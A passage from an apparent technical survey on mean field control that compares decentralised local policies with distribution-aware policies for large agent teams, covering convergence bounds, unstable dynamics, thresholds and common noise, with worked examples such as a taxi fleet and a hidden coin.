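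To bound ε, Mondal and colleagues estimate the sampling error of one step more directly than Gu and colleagues did. The variance of the number of agents in a state is at most the expected number, so the average error is at most the square root of the expected number. The expected numbers for the S states add up to N, and the sum of their square roots is largest when they all equal N/S. The total average error is therefore at most S√(N/S) = √(SN) agents, or √(S/N) as a fraction of the team. Gu and colleagues' corresponding bound is about 2.4 times as large.

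For 100 taxis, the formula gives an upper bound of about 7 percentage points on the average error in the busy share after one round of draws. The actual average error is about 3.6 points when all taxis stay put.

Errors from earlier steps add to this. After t steps, the expected distance between μᴺₜ and μₜ is at most

(2 + L_P)(√S + √A)/√N · (1 + S_P + S_P² + … + S_Pᵗ⁻¹).

Mondal and colleagues use this growth factor S_P for both policies, but it is larger than necessary for the local policy. Agents following the local policy do not react to the team's actual distribution, so L_Π drops out and an error can grow by a factor of at most 1 + 2L_P per step. The bound depends on the policy's smoothness because the benchmark policy does react to the distribution, which could magnify errors.

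### Observing and computing give the same bound

Bayraktar and Kara analyze both ways of running the policy, so the two can be compared directly. The agents compute the distribution in Theorem 14 and observe it in Theorem 17. Each theorem bounds the extra cost relative to a fully informed team, whose members may follow different rules.

Both bounds contain a term for errors in the agents' model of the environment, which vanishes if the model is correct. What remains is the same expression in both theorems:

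4γB · M_N / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK)).

M_N is the expected sampling error, which is of order 1/√N, and B is the largest possible cost in one step plus the Lipschitz constant of the cost. K bounds the growth of errors, and γK must be below 1. K is the sum of the Lipschitz constant of the transition rule and the largest difference that an agent's current state can make to its next one. Unlike S_P, K can be smaller than 1, because the effect of an agent's starting state may fade over time.

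The theorem of Mondal and colleagues uses a narrower benchmark class, so it leaves open whether a team could do far better with assigned roles, or with a policy that changes abruptly when the distribution crosses some level. Theorem 14 shows that, for large teams that meet its conditions, a local policy is nearly as good as anything the team could do with complete information, which rules out a large gain from either.

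However, the two theorems give only upper bounds, so equal bounds do not imply equal performance. In the two-site example with 100 agents and a discount factor of 0.9, agents who toss coins without seeing the resulting distribution incur a total penalty of about 0.36 after the start. The penalty is about 0.07 if they see the distribution and use it to correct the imbalance. Both penalties go to zero as the team grows, but the penalty remains several times smaller for agents who observe the distribution.

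The bounds can also be far larger than the actual losses. In the taxi model, a taxi incurs a cost of 7 per step in a quiet zone and 1 for relocating. Each taxi also incurs a penalty of 10(m − 0.4)², which grows as the busy share m moves away from 40 per cent. The discount factor γ is 0.7 and K is 1.3, so γK is 0.91, which just satisfies the condition.

With these numbers, the bound is roughly 1,000/√N, so a fleet of 10,000 taxis is guaranteed to lose no more than about 10. That guarantee is nearly meaningless, because an infinite fleet that starts evenly split and never relocates accumulates a penalty of only about 14.8 per taxi over the whole run. The bound falls to 1 at about a million taxis.

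Direct calculation, however, shows that if 100 taxis all stay put, their expected total cost per taxi is only about 0.07 higher than in an infinite fleet. This compares the same policy in two fleets, so it does not measure the loss relative to a fully informed team. But it does indicate that random variation adds little to the cost in this model, and that the size of the bound is a poor guide to how much it adds.

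### What the experiments measure

Bayraktar and Kara also simulated the taxi model. They applied the optimal policy for the infinite fleet to finite fleets of different sizes that started evenly split, and plotted the loss against N. They repeated this with policies based on two models learned from data. One model divided the possible distributions into six groups and treated all those in a group alike. The other fitted smooth functions of the busy share.

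In all three cases the loss fell at a rate similar to 1/√N. The policy from the smooth model did as well as the one from the true model, while the six-group version did slightly worse.

They measured the loss against the optimal cost of the infinite fleet, rather than the best cost a fleet of each size could achieve. They also do not specify whether the taxis observed the distribution or computed it. This matters because a fixed timetable should approach the infinite-fleet cost faster than 1/√N in such a smooth model. Random errors in the busy share are as likely to be positive as negative, so their first-order effects on the expected cost cancel. The remaining effect depends on the variance, which is of order 1/N. The curves support using the infinite-population policy in finite fleets, but do not clearly test computing the distribution.

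Mondal and colleagues tested the local policy directly, in a market of N cooperating firms. Each firm's product has one of Q quality levels, from 0 to Q − 1. At each step, a firm can invest or do nothing. If it does nothing, its quality stays the same. If it invests, its quality rises by a random amount, which tends to be smaller when the average quality in the market is high. A firm earns its quality level, minus half the average quality, minus 0.5 if it invests.

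They trained a policy for the infinite market with a small neural network. They then compared the earnings of N firms when the firms observed the actual distribution and when they computed it instead. One test varied the number of firms with ten quality levels, and the other varied the number of levels with 50 firms. Over 25 random seeds, the difference in earnings fell as the number of firms grew and rose with the number of quality levels, as the theorem suggests.

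The experiment compares the mean field policy with its own local version. Mondal and colleagues use the mean field policy as a stand-in for the true optimum for N firms, which they say is too hard to compute. But if the policy's neural network ignored the distribution, the two versions would behave identically and the error would be zero, however badly they performed.

The firms also influence one another only mildly. The average reward across the market is half the mean quality minus half the share of firms that invest, so it does not penalise the firms for being badly distributed. They affect one another's progress only through the mean quality. If 50 firms have qualities drawn uniformly at random from the ten levels, their mean quality has an expected value of 4.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.4. A shift of one standard deviation changes the scale of possible improvements by about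 7 per cent.

Quality also never falls, so the market eventually stops changing. Once the mean reaches 7, for example, a firm at level 6 can no longer improve, because its largest possible gain is 0.9 of a level, which the model rounds down to zero. Once the market stops changing, an observing firm has no new random errors to respond to. A model in which agents kept moving and were penalized for crowding would be a harder test.

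### Smaller losses with quadratic costs

The loss can shrink much faster than 1/√N. Huang and Yang (2020), in *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Social Optimization*, study agents whose states are real vectors that change continuously over a fixed period. The dynamics are linear, and the costs are quadratic in the agent's action and in the difference between its state and a multiple of the team's average state. Problems of this kind depend on the population only through its average, so agents do not need the whole distribution.

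In the local policy, agent i chooses the action

uᵢ = −ΘXᵢ − Θ₁X̄ − Θ₂,

where Xᵢ is its own state and X̄ is the average state in the infinite population. The coefficients Θ, Θ₁ and Θ₂ vary over time and come from equations whose size does not depend on the number of agents. Without common noise, X̄ is a deterministic function of time, and the agents can compute it before they start.

Huang and Yang compare this policy with the best centralised one, which uses the states of all agents. They prove that the difference in total cost stays bounded as the number of agents N grows, provided that the equations for the coefficients have a solution over the whole period. The loss per agent is therefore of order 1/N. An earlier method gave a bound of order √N on the total, or 1/√N per agent.

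A simple example shows where the faster rate comes from. Suppose each of N agents starts with an independent random error with mean 0 and variance 1, and can apply a correction. The penalty per agent is the square of the team's average error after correction, plus the average squared correction. If the agents observe the average error e, it is best for each to subtract e/2, which gives a penalty of e²/2. If they only compute the expected average, which is zero, they make no correction and the penalty is e². Since the average error has variance 1/N, the expected penalties are 1/(2N) and 1/N. Not observing the average therefore adds 1/(2N) to the expected penalty, or 0.005 for 100 agents.

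In the two-site example, by contrast, the cost is proportional to the size of the imbalance instead of its square, so a typical imbalance of order 1/√N causes a loss of order 1/√N. Whether a large team can ignore its random fluctuations depends partly on how sharply small deviations affect the cost.

### The starting distribution

The agents still need one piece of global information, the initial distribution μ₀. In Theorem 1 this is the actual distribution of the N agents at time 0, so Mondal and colleagues describe their policy as local only after that time. Someone has to collect the agents' positions once and send every agent the result. This is much easier than doing so at every step, and a designer may be able to avoid it by starting all the agents in a known place, such as a depot.

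Knowing the distribution from which the agents' initial states are drawn can also be enough. If the draws are independent, the actual starting distribution differs from the known one by an amount of order √(S/N). This is the same order as the sampling error of a single step, so the 1/√N rate still holds under the same conditions.

A larger mistake about μ₀ may fade or persist, depending on the population's dynamics. Suppose the taxis stay put and half of them start in busy zones, but a driver believes that 90 per cent do. The driver's computed busy shares are 0.9, 0.173, 0.283, 0.314 and 0.319, while the correct values are 0.5, 0.325, 0.321, 0.320 and 0.320. Within three steps, the error falls from 40 percentage points to less than one. If taxis never moved between busy and quiet zones, the error would stay at 40 points for the entire run.

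## Unstable dynamics, thresholds and long horizons

A local policy performs well only while the team's actual distribution stays close to the computed one. The taxi fleet stays close because most of any excess of taxis in busy zones disappears within one step. In other populations, such errors grow. If agents tend to join whichever group is already larger, a small majority that arises by chance can grow until it includes everyone, while each agent still computes an even split.

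Mondal et al. and Bayraktar and Kara both exclude such cases by assuming that the discount factor is small enough to offset the growth of errors, which is a stricter assumption than it looks.

### What the discount conditions require

In the theorem of Mondal and colleagues, an error in the distribution can grow by a factor of up to S_P = 1 + 2L_P + L_Π(1 + L_P) per step, while discounting multiplies its weight by γ. The effect of an initial error on the discounted reward t steps later is therefore at most proportional to (γS_P)ᵗ. The sum of these bounds over an infinite horizon is finite only if γS_P < 1.

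Since S_P is never below 1, the condition always limits how much weight the team can give to future rewards. If the transition rule has a Lipschitz constant L_P of 0.1 and the policies have a Lipschitz constant L_Π of 0.5, then S_P is 1.75 and γ must be below 0.57. A reward five steps away then counts for at most about 6 per cent of its undiscounted value. For γ = 0.9, S_P would have to be below 1.11. Even with L_P = 0.05, L_Π could then be at most about 0.01, so the policies could hardly respond to the distribution.

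The guarantee can be weak even when the condition holds. For example, the same constants could apply to a problem with γ = 0.5, ten states, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 for the reward. The first term of the bound is then about 4.6/√N and the second about 269/√N, for a total of about 274/√N. Every policy in this problem has a value between −2 and 2, so the values of two policies can differ by at most 4. The bound is uninformative until it falls below 4, which takes about 4,700 agents. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.4 takes about 470,000 agents. If γ rises from 0.5 to 0.55, γS_P rises to 0.96, and the bound is uninformative for teams of up to about 61,000 agents.

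Bayraktar and Kara assume γK < 1, where K can be smaller than 1. If their agents have a correct model, the expected distance between the actual and computed distributions after t steps is at most

2M_N(1 + K + K² + … + Kᵗ⁻¹),

where M_N is the sampling error of one round of draws. If K < 1, this never exceeds 2M_N/(1 − K), however long the team runs. If K > 1, the bound grows exponentially.

The actual error may shrink even when the bound grows. In the taxi model, K is 1.3, yet errors fade quickly if the taxis stay put. This is possible because K is a worst-case value over all distributions and policies, while a running team follows one policy along one path. A designer can check a particular policy by calculating how a small error grows or shrinks along that path.

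### A value function with an infinite slope

Bayraktar and Kara use γK < 1 to prove that the optimal cost is a Lipschitz function of the starting distribution. They need this property so that a finite team's small random errors have only proportionately small effects on later costs.

They give an example in which this fails. Each agent is in one of two states, and its actions have no effect. If a share a of the population is in state 0, each agent's next state is 0 with probability a². The cost of each step is a. The slope of a² reaches 2 at a = 1, and an agent's own state does not affect its next one, so K = 2.

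If a share a of the population starts in state 0, the share there after t steps is a raised to the power 2ᵗ. If everyone starts in state 0, everyone stays there, and with γ = 0.9 the total cost is 10. If 99 per cent start there, the share falls to 98 per cent, then 96, 92, 85, 72 and 53, and the total cost is about 4.8. Even a starting share of 99.99 per cent reduces the cost to about 7.4. As a approaches 1, the slope of the total cost approaches the sum of (2γ)ᵗ over all steps, which is infinite if γ is at least 1/2. With γ = 0.4, the slope never exceeds 5.

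A finite team can also behave differently from the infinite population here. Suppose one of 10,000 agents starts in state 1. On average, two agents are in state 1 at the next step and about four at the step after that. But in roughly one run in five, the number in state 1 falls to zero by chance, and the whole team stays in state 0 forever. In the infinite population, the same starting share always leads everyone to state 1.

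Even when the condition fails, the team's optimal cost approaches that of the infinite population for any discount factor below 1, provided the dynamics and costs are Lipschitz. Another theorem in the same paper proves this but gives no rate, and convergence can be very slow.

### An even split that does not last

The following example is invented for illustration and does not come from the literature. Agents have two states, and m is the share now in state 1. Each agent chooses u = −1, 0 or 1, and its next state is 1 with probability

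1/2 + 1.5(m − 1/2) + bu,

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. The constant b measures how much influence an agent has over its own next state. Actions are free, the cost of a step is the distance between m and 1/2, and the team starts evenly split.

In the infinite population, u = 0 keeps the share at exactly one half and the cost at zero. In a finite team, any excess in one state grows by half at each step, and every round of draws adds a new error with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√N). For 10,000 agents, each new error is about half a percentage point, and after ten steps the standard deviation of m is about 0.26, or 0.25 allowing for the floor and ceiling. Once more than five sixths of the agents are in one state, all of them are there from the next step on, even though the distribution they compute is still an even split.

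A larger team only delays this. With 100 times as many agents, each new error is ten times smaller, but if errors grow by 50% at each step, that growth cancels the reduction in fewer than six steps.

Agents who observe m can easily prevent the drift. If the share in state 1 is too high by d, each agent can choose u = −1 with probability 1.5d/b. On average this exactly cancels the pull towards the majority, so the standard deviation of m stays at about half a percentage point for 10,000 agents. An optimal population-aware policy for the infinite population must include a correction like this to perform well from uneven distributions too. But the local version of that policy always uses the computed value m = 1/2, so its correction is always zero.

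A different local policy can also keep the team balanced. Suppose agents in state 1 choose u = −1 and agents in state 0 choose u = 1. When state 1 has a majority, more agents push down than up, and the growth factor of an error falls from 1.5 to 1.5 − 2b. Errors therefore shrink if b is greater than 0.25. With b = 0.4, the factor is 0.7, and the standard deviation of m settles at about 0.4 percentage points even though no agent observes the distribution.

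This rule is no better than u = 0 in the limit problem, since both keep the infinite population evenly split at zero cost. If actions had even a tiny cost, the limit problem would favour u = 0, which performs very badly for a finite team. Simulating a finite team would immediately show the difference.

With b = 0.2, however, an agent that pushes against its own state reduces the growth factor only to 1.1. No rule that uses only the agent's current state can do better, so errors keep growing. Agents that observe m can still correct them. Whether a team needs to observe its distribution therefore depends on both the team's size and how strongly agents can influence their own states.

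### How slowly the loss shrinks

Under u = 0, an error of order 1/√N takes about ln(√N)/ln(1.5) steps to spread to the whole team. This is about 11 steps for 10,000 agents and 17 for a million. From then on, the team pays nearly the maximum cost at every step, and only discounting makes those costs small. The total loss is therefore roughly proportional to γ raised to that number of steps, which equals

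N^(−|ln γ| / (2 ln 1.5)).

For γ = 0.9, the loss under u = 0 shrinks only as N^(−0.13). It is about 1.6 for 10,000 agents and 0.9 for a million, and the highest possible total is 4.5. Agents who observe m and correct the drift lose about 0.04 and 0.004 at the same team sizes. Halving the loss under u = 0 takes about 200 times as many agents, whereas a loss of order 1/√N halves with four times as many.

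The usual rate returns if γ is below 2/3, because discounting then outweighs the growth of errors. Without discounting, the loss does not vanish. Every finite team that follows u = 0 eventually gathers in one state, so its long-run average cost is 1/2 per step, whatever its size.

Motte and Pham proved a general bound of this kind. For finitely many states and actions, their error is of order 1/√N raised to the power

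min(1, |ln γ| / ln(2K_F)),

where K_F is the Lipschitz constant of one step of the dynamics, and the power is 1 if 2K_F is at most 1. The full 1/√N rate holds if 2γK_F < 1. Above that level the bound still shrinks as N grows, but more slowly, because Motte and Pham take into account that two distributions can only be so far apart. They describe the same two phases as in the example. At first the finite and infinite populations remain close because the dynamics are smooth. Later they may be far apart, but discounting has made the remaining rewards small.

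In the example, K_F is 1.5 and γ is 0.9, so the power is about 0.096 and the guaranteed rate is N^(−0.048). The actual rate, N^(−0.13), is somewhat better. The difference comes from the factor 2 in 2K_F, which allows for errors in both an agent's own state and the distribution. Under u = 0, an agent's own state has no direct effect on its next one, and without the factor 2 the formula gives the actual rate.

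The theorem applies to policies that respond to an agent's own past random shocks instead of its current state. It therefore covers u = 0 but not the rule that pushes against the agent's current state.

### Thresholds

A threshold can make the infinite population a misleading model of a finite team after a single round of random draws. Cui and colleagues describe a population that starts evenly divided between two states, with dynamics, observations or rewards that jump between regimes when the shares are exactly equal. The infinite population is only in the regime at exactly one half, whereas a finite team goes through all the regimes because its shares fall randomly on either side.

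For example, suppose a power line fails if more than half of the agents use it, and each agent independently uses it with probability one half. In the infinite population, the line never fails. With 100 agents it fails in about 46 per cent of runs, and with 10,000 in about 49.6 per cent. Discounting does not help, because the line can fail immediately, and adding agents makes failure slightly more likely.

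Optimisation can produce such coincidences, so they need not be rare. If using the line is valuable, the best plan for the infinite population has exactly half of the agents use it. A designer can protect a finite team by leaving a margin below the threshold. If each of 10,000 agents uses the line with probability 0.48, the threshold is four standard deviations above the mean, and the line fails in about one run in 30,000. The margin can shrink in proportion to 1/√N as the team grows.

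Cui and colleagues therefore require the model to be continuous, and their main assumption is that it is Lipschitz. A steep but continuous change satisfies this assumption and may still need a very large team. If the probability of failure rises from 0 to 1 as usage goes from 49 to 51 per cent, the mean field limit is accurate only when random variation in usage is well below one percentage point. With 2,500 agents, this variation is about one point, so the team must be much larger.

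Jumps in the policy itself matter less for local agents. An agent with a timetable uses the computed distribution, so random variation in the team cannot push it across a threshold in its policy. Cui and colleagues therefore drop their smoothness condition on policies when there are finitely many states and each agent's observation depends only on its own state.

### Lower bounds from mean field games

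The bounds from Mondal and colleagues and from Bayraktar and Kara are upper bounds, so they do not rule out better proofs that remove the exponential growth. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, show that no proof can remove it for mean field games without further conditions on the dynamics. Their results concern self-interested players, so they measure error by exploitability, the most that one player can gain by changing only its own policy.

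Suppose that one step of the population's dynamics magnifies an error by at most a factor of L. Yardim and colleagues prove that if N players use the equilibrium policy of the infinite game for H steps, their exploitability is at most of order

H²(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))/√N.

They then construct a game with six states and two actions in which exponential growth occurs. The players start evenly divided between a left and a right state. Every second step, their chances of going left or right depend on the share of players on each side, and these chances change from 0 to 1 as that share crosses a narrow band around one half. In the infinite game, the population returns to an even split every second step. In a finite game, the initial random imbalance is at least 1/√N with probability at least one tenth. It then grows about fivefold every two steps, and the expected number of steps until all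 the players are on one side is of order ln N.

As a result, either N is at least of order 2^H, or every player's exploitability is at least proportional to H. Ignoring constant factors, a game of 20 steps needs about a million players for the equilibrium to be accurate, and a game of 40 steps needs about a trillion.

For infinite-horizon games with a discount factor γ above about 0.71, they prove that exploitability can be at least of order N^(−log₂(1/γ)), or about N^(−0.15) when γ = 0.9. The formula is the same as for the invented two-state team, but with errors growing by a factor of √2 per step instead of 1.5. As γ approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero, and in that limit exploitability no longer vanishes as the number of players grows.

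These theorems bound exploitability, which measures an individual's gain from deviating, so they do not give a lower bound on a cooperative team's loss. But part of the H-step result concerns only how the population moves. It shows that the expected distance between the actual and computed distributions can be at least of order 2^H/√N, until that distance reaches a constant size. This holds for any population that follows the same policy under the same dynamics, whatever its members' objectives.

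A planner could choose a more stable policy. Yardim and colleagues note that the finite game in their construction also has a different policy whose exploitability per step is of order (ln N)/H, which becomes small in long games. As in the invented example, the finite system has a good solution that the limit problem does not identify.

The exponential growth disappears if the dynamics never magnify errors, and exploitability in the discounted game is then at most of order 1/((1 − γ)³√N). The dynamics never magnify errors when an agent's transitions do not depend on the population. In that case, agents who follow a timetable move independently of one another, even if their rewards depend on the distribution. Even after a thousand steps, the error in the distribution is no larger than the usual bound for one round of draws.

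### Running for a long time

Many teams, such as taxi fleets and communication networks, have no fixed end date, and a designer may care about their average cost per step. This objective has no discounting to limit the effect of errors. In *Infinite Horizon Average Cost Optimality Criteria for Mean-Field Control*, Bayraktar and Kara (2023) assume either a minorization condition, which ensures that the effect of the team's initial joint state decays exponentially fast, or an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the transition rule. They show that the infinite-population solution is near-optimal for a large enough team when all agents apply it symmetrically.

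For a long run, a designer might use a stable distribution, one that the policy leaves unchanged, instead of a timetable. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately stable distribution is PPAD-complete in general. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game, which researchers believe no algorithm can do in polynomial time. The result holds for a fixed policy, so it does not depend on whether the agents cooperate. The distribution is still easy to compute one step at a time, but it may never converge.

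Most results on the speed of convergence assume a fixed horizon, and their constants may grow with it. *Uniform-in-time convergence and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (Bayraktar and Jian, 2026) makes this criticism and proves a bound that does not depend on the horizon. It studies linear dynamics and quadratic costs under stabilizability conditions, which roughly mean that some feedback rule can keep the system stable. The theorem compares the best policy for N agents with the solution for the infinite population. However, the finite team's controls are centralised, so each agent's action may depend on the states of all the others.

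That difference can be decisive. In another invented example, agent i has a real-valued state Xᵢ that drifts at rate 2X̄ᴺ + uᵢ, where X̄ᴺ is the team's average state, and also receives independent random shocks of unit variance per unit of time. Its cost is Xᵢ² + uᵢ² per unit of time. The best long-run policy for agents who observe the average is

uᵢ = −Xᵢ − 3.24X̄ᴺ.

Under this policy, the average returns quickly to zero after a disturbance. If the average starts at zero, it stays there in the infinite population, so the local version is uᵢ = −Xᵢ. The local policy controls the agents' individual deviations but is too weak to control their average, which then grows exponentially. With 10,000 agents, the standard deviation of the average is about 1.05 after five units of time. When agents observe the average, its long-run standard deviation is about 0.005.

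Huang and Yang's theorem still applies over any fixed duration. The loss per agent is then of order 1/N, but it grows exponentially with the duration.

Agents could react more strongly to their own states. The rule uᵢ = −kXᵢ stabilises the average if k is greater than 2, but it also makes agents overreact to their individual shocks. Under any such rule, the long-run cost per agent is more than 1.25 for every team size, whereas it approaches 1 as the team grows if agents observe the average.

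## Randomness shared by all agents

Stable dynamics keep a large team close to its computed distribution, but only if there is a single distribution to compute. Common noise, such as a rainstorm or a price rise, affects all agents together, so the population can follow any of several paths, each with its own distribution. An agent that does not know which path the population is on cannot compute the right distribution, however large the team.

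### Why common noise does not average out

Adding weather to the taxi fleet shows the difference between individual and common noise. Suppose a taxi that stays in a quiet zone is in a busy one at the next step with probability 0.2 in dry weather, as before, but 0.4 in rain. It rains at each step with probability one half, and all taxis stay put. If an infinite fleet starts evenly split between quiet and busy zones, the share in busy zones falls to 32.5 per cent after a dry step and 42.5 per cent after a wet one.

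In a fleet of N taxis, the variance of the busy share after one step is about

0.224/N + 0.0025.

The first term comes from the taxis' separate random moves and shrinks as the fleet grows. The second comes from the weather and does not depend on N. The standard deviation falls from 6.9 percentage points with 100 taxis to 5.02 with 10,000, and it never falls below 5.

The law of large numbers still holds for each weather history separately. After two steps, the busy share of an infinite fleet is 32.1 per cent if both steps were dry, 32.9 if it rained only in the first, 45.6 if it rained only in the second and 44.4 if both were wet. A very large fleet ends up close to whichever of these four numbers matches its weather history.

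Motte and Pham prove a general version of this result, called conditional propagation of chaos. As N grows, the team's distribution converges to the conditional distribution of one agent's state and action, given the common noise. Their proof applies the same common noise to the finite team and the infinite population, so only the individual noise can make them differ.

The update equation for the infinite population therefore gains a random input, the common shock ε⁰:

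μₜ₊₁ = Φ(μₜ, hₜ, ε⁰ₜ₊₁).

The planner's problem is no longer deterministic, and its recursion must average over the next shock. In the notation used above, the version that Carmona and Laurière give becomes

Q(μ, h) = r̄(μ, h) + γ E[ max over h′ of Q(Φ(μ, h, ε⁰), h′) ].

Only the common shock remains random in this recursion.

### A hidden coin

Common noise can make local information much less valuable than the distribution, as in this invented example. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides it. Each agent's local state is either heads or tails, and independently matches the coin with probability 0.6, so about 60 per cent of a large team is in the matching state. Each agent guesses which side came up and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

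Agents that see the population distribution can name the majority's side. The majority matches the coin about 98 per cent of the time in a team of 101 and almost always in a team of 1,001, so these agents earn almost 1 each.

An agent that sees only its own state does best by naming that state, which earns 0.6 on average. Assigning different rules to different agents does not help, because the team's expected reward is the average of its members' chances of being right, and no member's chance can exceed 0.6. The loss from not seeing the distribution is about 0.38 for 101 agents and approaches 0.4 as the team grows.

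Computing the distribution from the model does not replace observing it. Under the model, the share of agents in heads is about 60 or 40 per cent, with equal probability. These average to an even split, which a large team almost never has. An agent that used this average to find the majority would get a tie. If it then guessed at random, it would earn 0.5, less than it would earn by naming its own state.

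Without common noise, an agent can infer almost nothing about the rest of a large team from its own state, so the local algorithm of Mondal and colleagues loses little by ignoring that state when it updates the distribution. With common noise, an agent's own state is evidence about the other agents' states. Suppose the coin is tossed once and each agent's state is redrawn at every step, matching the coin with probability 0.6. An agent that guesses the side it has seen most often is right with probability 0.65 after three steps, 0.68 after five and 0.98 after 101. If the coin is instead tossed again at every step, past states don't help an agent guess the current side, and in a very large team each agent loses 0.4 per step, or 4 in total with a discount factor of 0.9.

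The same calculation applies to a team that does not know its initial distribution. Suppose that either 60 or 40 per cent of the agents start in heads, with equal probability, and the agents do not know which. This uncertainty has the same effect as the hidden coin. Wibault, Forkel and colleagues use this equivalence in *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (2026) to treat a random initial distribution as part of the initial common noise.

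Agents that know the distribution of the initial states face only sampling error, but if they do not know which of two distributions applies, a larger team does not reduce that uncertainty.

However, an unknown start is a single shock, and its effects may fade within a few steps, as they do in the taxi fleet without weather. Any loss is then limited to those steps, though it still does not shrink as N grows. Weather that changes at every step, by contrast, keeps creating new uncertainty.

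### When every agent observes the common noise

Agents that all see the common noise can still compute the distribution for themselves. Each starts from the known initial distribution and updates it at every step using the shock that has just occurred. Drivers who see a wet step followed by a dry one all compute a busy share of 32.9 per cent, without seeing one another.

A fixed timetable is no longer practical because it would need a separate entry for every weather history, and there are over a million possible histories after 20 steps. Instead, each driver must know the transition rule and use it to update the distribution at each step.

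Missing one shock may not cause a serious error. A driver who missed the weather at the first step but saw it at the second would be wrong by about one percentage point at most, because the weather's effect on the fleet fades quickly. In a population where such effects never faded, one missed shock could cause a permanent error.

Motte and Pham designed their model for a planner who wants to influence many people through their phones or computers. The planner generally cannot observe states such as political opinions or health, but people's devices record much of what drives those states, such as their habits and surroundings. Public information acts as common noise. Each person's device chooses an action using only that person's initial information, their past individual noise and the past common noise.

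Their convergence rates for finite teams hold under this kind of common noise. They also prove that in the infinite population, the best policy of this type achieves as high a reward as the best randomised feedback policy, provided that agents' initial information includes enough randomness. In that limit, agents who know the history of the common noise gain nothing by also observing the distribution.

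### Shared environment states

Common noise often takes the form of a shared environment variable that all agents can see. In the 2023 model of Mondal and colleagues, the environment state g affects every agent's rewards and transitions, and its own next value depends on g and on the population's states and actions. For any particular sequence of environment states, the distribution of the infinite population is deterministic:

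μₜ₊₁ = P^MF(μₜ, gₜ, πₜ),

where P^MF is the update rule for a given environment state. Agents that know μ₀ and the policy, and have seen g₀ to gₜ, can therefore compute μₜ₊₁.

The usual proof of the 1/√N bound does not work directly because it treats agents' states as independent draws. If each agent's state includes g, the combined states share a component and are correlated. Random variation in a finite team can also change the path of g. Mondal and colleagues instead average over all possible paths of g and replace the team's behaviour with that of the infinite population one step at a time. Under the same kind of discount condition, the error is of the same order as without an environment state and does not depend on the number of environment states.

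Their theorem covers policies that take the team's actual distribution as an input, so it does not directly prove that agents can compute the distribution instead. However, the argument for a team without common noise extends to this case, because the agents' next local states are still independent draws given the current states, actions and environment. Over any fixed number of steps, the computed distribution therefore stays within order 1/√N of the actual one. Agents use the environment states that actually occurred in this computation, which helps even if the infinite population would have produced different ones.

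Cui, Tahir and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Time Mean Field Control with Environment States*, study policies that use only the agent's own state and the environment state. They prove that, for continuous rewards and environment dynamics, the best policy for the infinite population is near-optimal in a large enough team, even compared with policies that differ between agents but use the same kind of information. Their main example has many schedulers sending jobs to a few queues. Each scheduler can reach only some of the queues, and these form its local state. The environment state is the number of jobs in each queue, which all schedulers see. If too many schedulers choose the same queue, it fills up and jobs are lost.

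The proof assumes that at every step, each agent gets a new local state drawn independently from the same known distribution μ₀, whatever it did before. The distribution of local states is therefore always close to μ₀, so agents don't need to track it. Cui and colleagues call this a strong assumption and expect similar results for agents whose states evolve, but leave the proof to later work. *Major-Minor Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) allows local states to evolve and obtains near-optimal policies as N grows, but these policies observe the population distribution as well as the shared state.

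Common noise also changes how agents run the local policy for linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In Huang and Yang's model, the shared shocks make the average state X̄ of the infinite population follow a random path, so agents must update X̄ as the shocks arrive instead of computing it in advance. The bound of order 1/N on the loss per agent still holds, provided every agent has the current value of X̄.

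### When agents observe the distribution but not the noise

Population-aware policies still work when agents cannot see the common noise, if the shocks are independent over time. Past shocks then affect the future only through the agents' current states. Carmona and Laurière therefore define closed-loop policies that use an agent's own state and the current distribution, but not the history of the noise. The planner may add a random signal shared by all agents. In the hidden-coin example, the distribution is useful because agents can infer the coin's outcome from it.

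If the common noise persists, the distribution alone may not be enough to predict what happens next. For example, if rain at one step makes rain at the next more likely, two fleets with the same share of busy agents have different prospects when only one is in the rain. In the model of Wibault and colleagues, the aggregate state therefore consists of both the distribution and the current common noise.

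Agents can sometimes infer the noise from changes in the distribution. If the fleet starts evenly split, a driver can guess that it rained if the next busy share is above 37.5 per cent. Random variation makes this guess wrong about one time in seven in a fleet of 100 taxis, but almost never in a fleet of 10,000. If the weather affected fares but not where taxis went, agents could not infer it from the distribution.

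Wibault and colleagues remark that policies need the distribution as an input only when there is common noise. This is true for an infinite population with a known initial distribution, because without common noise the distribution is a function of time. A finite team may need to observe its distribution even without common noise, to correct random errors that would otherwise grow.

A policy that takes the population distribution as an input can also handle an unknown initial distribution. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2025) trains such policies over several initial distributions. Its agents play a game, so they are trained to reach an equilibrium rather than a team optimum.

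### A public signal

Agents may see neither the distribution nor the noise but share a partial signal about them, such as a price or a reported infection rate. In the coin example, suppose the team receives a public signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. If agents see only this signal and their own states, the best rule is for all of them to follow the signal. Each agent then earns 0.8 on average, compared with 0.6 from its own state alone. The agents are right or wrong together, so a larger team does not reduce the error.

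Wibault and colleagues study such signals in mean field games. A policy that uses each agent's full private history would require tracking the distribution over all possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with time. Their policy therefore uses only the agent's current state and the history of public signals. In their experiments, the algorithm converged about ten times faster than methods that do not use a model of the agents' dynamics.

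This saving relies on the assumption that an agent's past states and actions add nothing to what its current state and the public history reveal about the population. Wibault and colleagues acknowledge that this does not always hold and give a counterexample. It also fails in the coin example if the coin stays the same while agents' states change, because an agent's past states then help it identify the coin.

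### When agents observe neither

Agents that cannot observe the distribution, the shared noise or a public signal may be unable to approach the performance of an informed team, however large the team is. In the one-step coin example, the best local policy is for each agent to name its own state, but this falls almost 0.4 short of the informed team's performance. In such cases, near-optimality can only be guaranteed relative to policies that have the same limited information.

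Bayraktar and Kara (2026), in *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations*, prove such a guarantee. All N agents share one hidden state xₜ, which changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, νₜᴺ, wₜ),

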